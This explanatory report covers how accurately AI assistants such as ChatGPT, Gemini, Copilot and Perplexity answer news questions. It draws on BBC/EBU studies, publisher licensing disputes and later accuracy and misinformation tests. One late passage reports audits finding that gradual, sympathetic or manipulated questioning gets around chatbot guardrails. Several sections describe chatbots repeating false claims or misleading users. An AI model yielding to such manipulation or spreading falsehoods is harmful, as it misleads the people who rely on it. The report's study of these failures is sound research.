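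These differences partly follow from how far publishers can block each tool. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, explains that a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google's search results, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawlers too, yet Perplexity cited it more than any other news source. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Perplexity insisted that it respected robots.txt, but said it also worked with outside crawlers and had updated its agreements with them so that they would respect it too.

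City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's response to the findings, which was that it respected the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not want ChatGPT to use their content. The IPPR result is consistent with this and differs from late 2023, when ChatGPT linked to BBC pages despite the block. OpenAI also described itself as the only major AI company with partnerships with leading British publishers. This seems to conflict with Press Gazette's list, in which Google has deals with the Guardian and the Financial Times.

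The BBC therefore has no good option. If it blocks an assistant and the company complies, the assistant is much less likely to garble BBC articles, but it still answers questions using other sources. If the BBC allows access, more people see its reporting, along with errors like those its reviewers found, and it loses its main leverage over the company. Commercial publishers mostly risk losing clicks and subscribers, but the BBC relies on a licence fee that most British households pay, which is harder to defend if its journalism is missing from what IPPR calls the country's most widely used AI tool. The BBC had apparently neither kept its articles out of Perplexity nor been paid for them.

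IPPR described its test as small, and an AI model wrote the queries. IPPR counted citations but did not check the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers were worse because they did not cite the BBC.

### Regulation and licensing in 2026

In January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Google responded that it was exploring an opt-out control. Tobitt reported that the regulator put off deciding on payment, saying it would wait 12 months to see what its first measures achieved. That October, newspaper chief executives and editors asked the prime minister to back a bill on AI transparency, according to Tobitt's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (2026).

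Meanwhile, more publishers were signing deals. In *The prisoner's dilemma*, Ponsford (2026) applied the term to the agreements Google was offering in Britain, which brought short-term cash and some traffic but might harm the industry's future. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by giving in, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had held out together. A publisher that refuses Google's money may only make room for a rival's articles. IPPR's answer was collective licensing, in which publishers negotiate as a group.

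The BBC was not on Press Gazette's list of licensing deals in June 2026, but later that year it signed one with Apple, which it had complained about in 2024. On 30 November, Apple announced partnerships with news publishers for its assistant, Siri AI. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026) reports that Siri AI will draw on the publishers' past and current stories and link to its sources. According to Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses*, Apple is paying the publishers but did not disclose how much.

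The deal gives the BBC payment and links, but it may not make the answers more accurate. The Tow Center tested eight AI search tools and found that licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citations (*We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*, Columbia Journalism Review).

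## The repeat in 2025 and the evidence up to late 2026

The BBC repeated the study on a much larger scale. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the BBC and 21 other public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. The broadcasters came from 18 countries and included Radio France, Ukraine's Suspilne and NPR, the American public radio network. The EBU led the project with the BBC and published the results that October.

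### The second round

All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, which the BBC and the EBU had chosen from real searches. They included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Some broadcasters added questions about their own countries. As before, the testers asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the block for the test. This time all the testers used the assistants' free versions.

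The EBU reports that journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

Gemini's result is mostly due to problems with its links. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and having no direct links counted as a serious problem. Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with these problems. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

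Gemini did best on general accuracy. Journalists found significant factual problems in 94 of its 675 answers (14%), compared with 135 of ChatGPT's 678 (20%). Gemini did worst on misquotation, which the published accuracy figures also count, so those figures put all four assistants between 18% and 22%. In December 2024, Gemini had been clearly the least accurate of the four.

Many of the errors resembled those of the first round. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that included the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were reporting.

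The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

### Had the assistants improved?

To measure change, the BBC compared 362 of its own answers from the first round with 237 from the second. Roughly half of the second-round answers were to core questions, and the rest were to questions the BBC had added. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for each change, assuming every answer is independent.

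| Significant issues with | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% | −14 points | ±8 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | −6 | ±7 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | −9 | ±6 |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% | −9 | ±4 |

Chance could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, but not the overall fall. The true margins of error are somewhat wider because the four assistants' answers to the same question are not fully independent. But the margin for the overall fall would reach 14 points only if those answers had a correlation of about 0.7, which seems high for four separate products.

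Better assistants are probably part of the explanation, but the test also changed. The 22 broadcasters had to coordinate, so they settled the core questions further in advance, and fewer questions concerned fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. The reviewers also used five criteria instead of seven. In the first round, an answer could count towards the 51% solely because of problems with its impartiality or its use of BBC content, and neither was a criterion in the second. The EBU compared only measures used in both rounds, but it used the BBC's 51% as first published.

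In the second round, project teams also checked whether the evidence supported each "significant" rating, a step the BBC did not describe for the first round. The check would have removed some unjustified ratings, but it was unlikely to catch errors that the reviewers had missed.

The switch to free versions probably made the 2025 results worse, since the BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants in 2024. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

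Gemini's results are the best evidence of real progress. The share of its BBC answers with serious inaccuracies fell from 46% to 25%, a large drop even allowing for the small samples, and the share with serious context problems fell from 36% to 5%. Copilot's accuracy also improved, but Perplexity's did not. In the second round, each of the four assistants had serious accuracy problems in 20% to 29% of its answers, so the average improved mainly because the weakest assistants caught up.

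Refusals fell from 13 to one. This helps people with legitimate questions about politicians, but an assistant that answers nearly everything also has more chances to be wrong.

The 45% from the full study is not comparable with the 51%, because it includes answers in 14 languages, rated by journalists at 22 organisations who may have differed in strictness. The assistants also provided direct links less consistently outside English. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 47% of the BBC's answers but 72% across all broadcasters. Subtracting 45 from 51 gives a fall of six points, less than half the fall in the BBC's own results.

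The BBC and the EBU published a toolkit for AI developers alongside the study. It has a checklist for a good answer to a news question and a classification of the errors to fix. EBU (2025) announced that its members were also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws and wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU campaigned under the slogan "Facts In: Facts Out". Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* covers a conference talk that used a version of the slogan as its title.

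No third round seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The time required may be one reason, as journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, although the answers behind it were more than a year old.

### Newer models and the day's news

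Other researchers have tested newer models, though none has repeated the BBC's method. The closest study in subject is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). For 14 days in February 2026, the mostly Stanford-based team produced 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's stories on six BBC News services. They put the questions, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, to six models that could search the web.

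Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead means little. But these are impressive scores on stories only hours old, especially as most of the models found the same facts elsewhere and rarely or never cited the BBC. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and Claude in none, probably because their makers respect the BBC's block.

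Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the team asked questions both with and without answer options on one day in April, average accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without. The resulting error rate of around 30% measures something different from the BBC's 31% for serious inaccuracies in 2024. Suzgun and colleagues asked for exact details, such as a figure or a place, and marked answers against a key. The BBC asked broader questions and had journalists judge whether errors could mislead.

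Most errors came from the search step. In 39% of the wrong answers, the model had not found relevant material, and in another 33% it had relied on a related source with different details. About 3% came from misreading the right source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a Hindi question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who were Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services.

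Outdated information caused under 2% of the errors, though it had been a common complaint in both BBC rounds. This may be a real improvement, but the questions also included the current date, which ordinary users rarely mention.

The models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. The team inserted one false detail, of the kind a user might misremember, into questions from the US and Canada service. Four leading models had scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time.

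Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, tested longer answers in spring 2026. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

Forum AI counted any verifiable error, however small. The closest figure from the EBU's 2025 round is the share of answers with at least a minor inaccuracy, which was 48% overall and 51% for ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT had become considerably more accurate by 2026, when it ran on newer models such as GPT-5.5. However, the questions were different, and Forum AI used AI judges to score the answers. It had calibrated these judges until they agreed with its human experts 86% of the time, which left a disagreement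 rate of 14%, higher than ChatGPT's error rate.

Forum AI also led with a combined figure, reporting that 90% of answers about the American midterm elections had a flaw in accuracy, neutrality or choice of sources. This figure is easy to misread because, like the BBC's 51%, it is much higher than the share of answers with factual errors, which Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts at nearly 36%.

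The two tests of 2026 also produced very different rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the weakest of the leading models in the Stanford test, while ChatGPT was easily the most accurate in Forum AI's. OpenAI's compliance with the BBC's block may have lowered GPT-5's score on questions taken from BBC articles, but Claude cited the BBC even less and did better. The newer ChatGPT models and the different kinds of question probably explain more of the difference. These results give little basis for calling one assistant the most reliable for news in general.

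### False claims, fake pictures and old rules

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tests whether chatbots repeat them. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025). Euronews (2025) reported rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 46% for Perplexity.

NewsGuard partly attributed the rise to chatbots no longer declining to answer, as their non-response rate had fallen from 31% to zero. But this seems to explain only about half of the rise. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated a false claim in 18% of all cases, so about 26% of their answers repeated a false claim, compared with 35% a year later.

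Chatbots did better in a newer test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, two questions about each story. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

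NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which neither BBC round had done. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

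That lead is suggestive at best. It barely exceeds the margin of error even if every result is independent, and one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have lowered the search engines' score. But NPR graded search engines generously, since one sound link was enough to pass, even though a user might never have clicked on it. Google disputed the method and called the questions "rare".

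The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots, and they left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. Google's summaries mostly got the stories right, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got worse results in a trial that began in February 2026. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They found 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences.

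Full Fact did not give the number of questions asked, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate. The charity also accessed the models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that this was not what ordinary ChatGPT users see. OpenAI added that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the charity's own fact checks may already have been online.

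The assistants are likely to be weakest in the first hours of a story, because they depend on someone having already checked the facts. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once Full Fact had published its fact-check. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered.

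Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility". Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which appears to cover the same test, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

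The findings were more mixed than the Disrupts headline implies. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented outdated policies as current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. ChatGPT and Perplexity had made the same kind of mistake about the energy price cap in the BBC's first round. Repeating the questions daily improves on the BBC's method, which used each question only once, because it shows whether an error persists from one day to the next.

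Three audits that August, covered in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026), looked at safeguards more than news accuracy. They found that gradual, sympathetic or manipulated questioning could get around a model's guardrails. Jordaan argued more broadly that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend credibility to a conspiracy theory through poor context, which a test with an answer key would miss.

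All of these tests graded answers. The British government's AI Security Institute instead measured what people believed before and after they researched four political issues with either a chatbot or internet search. It found that chatbot users came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as search users. That held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The experiment covered one country, one election and short sessions, so it doesn't rule out harm from an occasional serious error. But it is direct evidence against the idea that chatbots generally leave people worse informed.

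### Who uses assistants for news, and whom they blame

The BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed British adults in 2025. According to the foreword to the EBU study, just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, including almost half of those under 35. 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors, and respondents held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. These answers support the BBC's fear for its reputation better than anything in its first study, but respondents were predicting their own reactions and may react differently to a real mistake.

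Estimates of how many people get news from AI vary. One in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey in which the BBC still dominated as a news source (Ponsford, 2026). The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, gives lower figures. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide, but it did not change in Britain or the United States (Tobitt, 2026).

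The Reuters Institute also ran a separate survey in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports that 9% used AI for news in the six countries with earlier data, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Ofcom's figure is about twice as high, perhaps because Ofcom asked a broader question or covered a longer period.

Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) gives 44% for active users in the larger survey, so the level of trust evidently depends on how the pollsters ask. In Simon's survey, 64% of people said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and only 21% because it was more reliable than other sources.

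The Decoder also reports that only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources. Most users would therefore miss an error like Copilot's reliance on a 2022 page about Scottish independence.

Many more people see AI answers without choosing to use an assistant. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the previous week. Neither BBC round tested these summaries. The EBU considered adding Google's AI Overviews in 2025 but left them out because Google often did not show them for the core questions.
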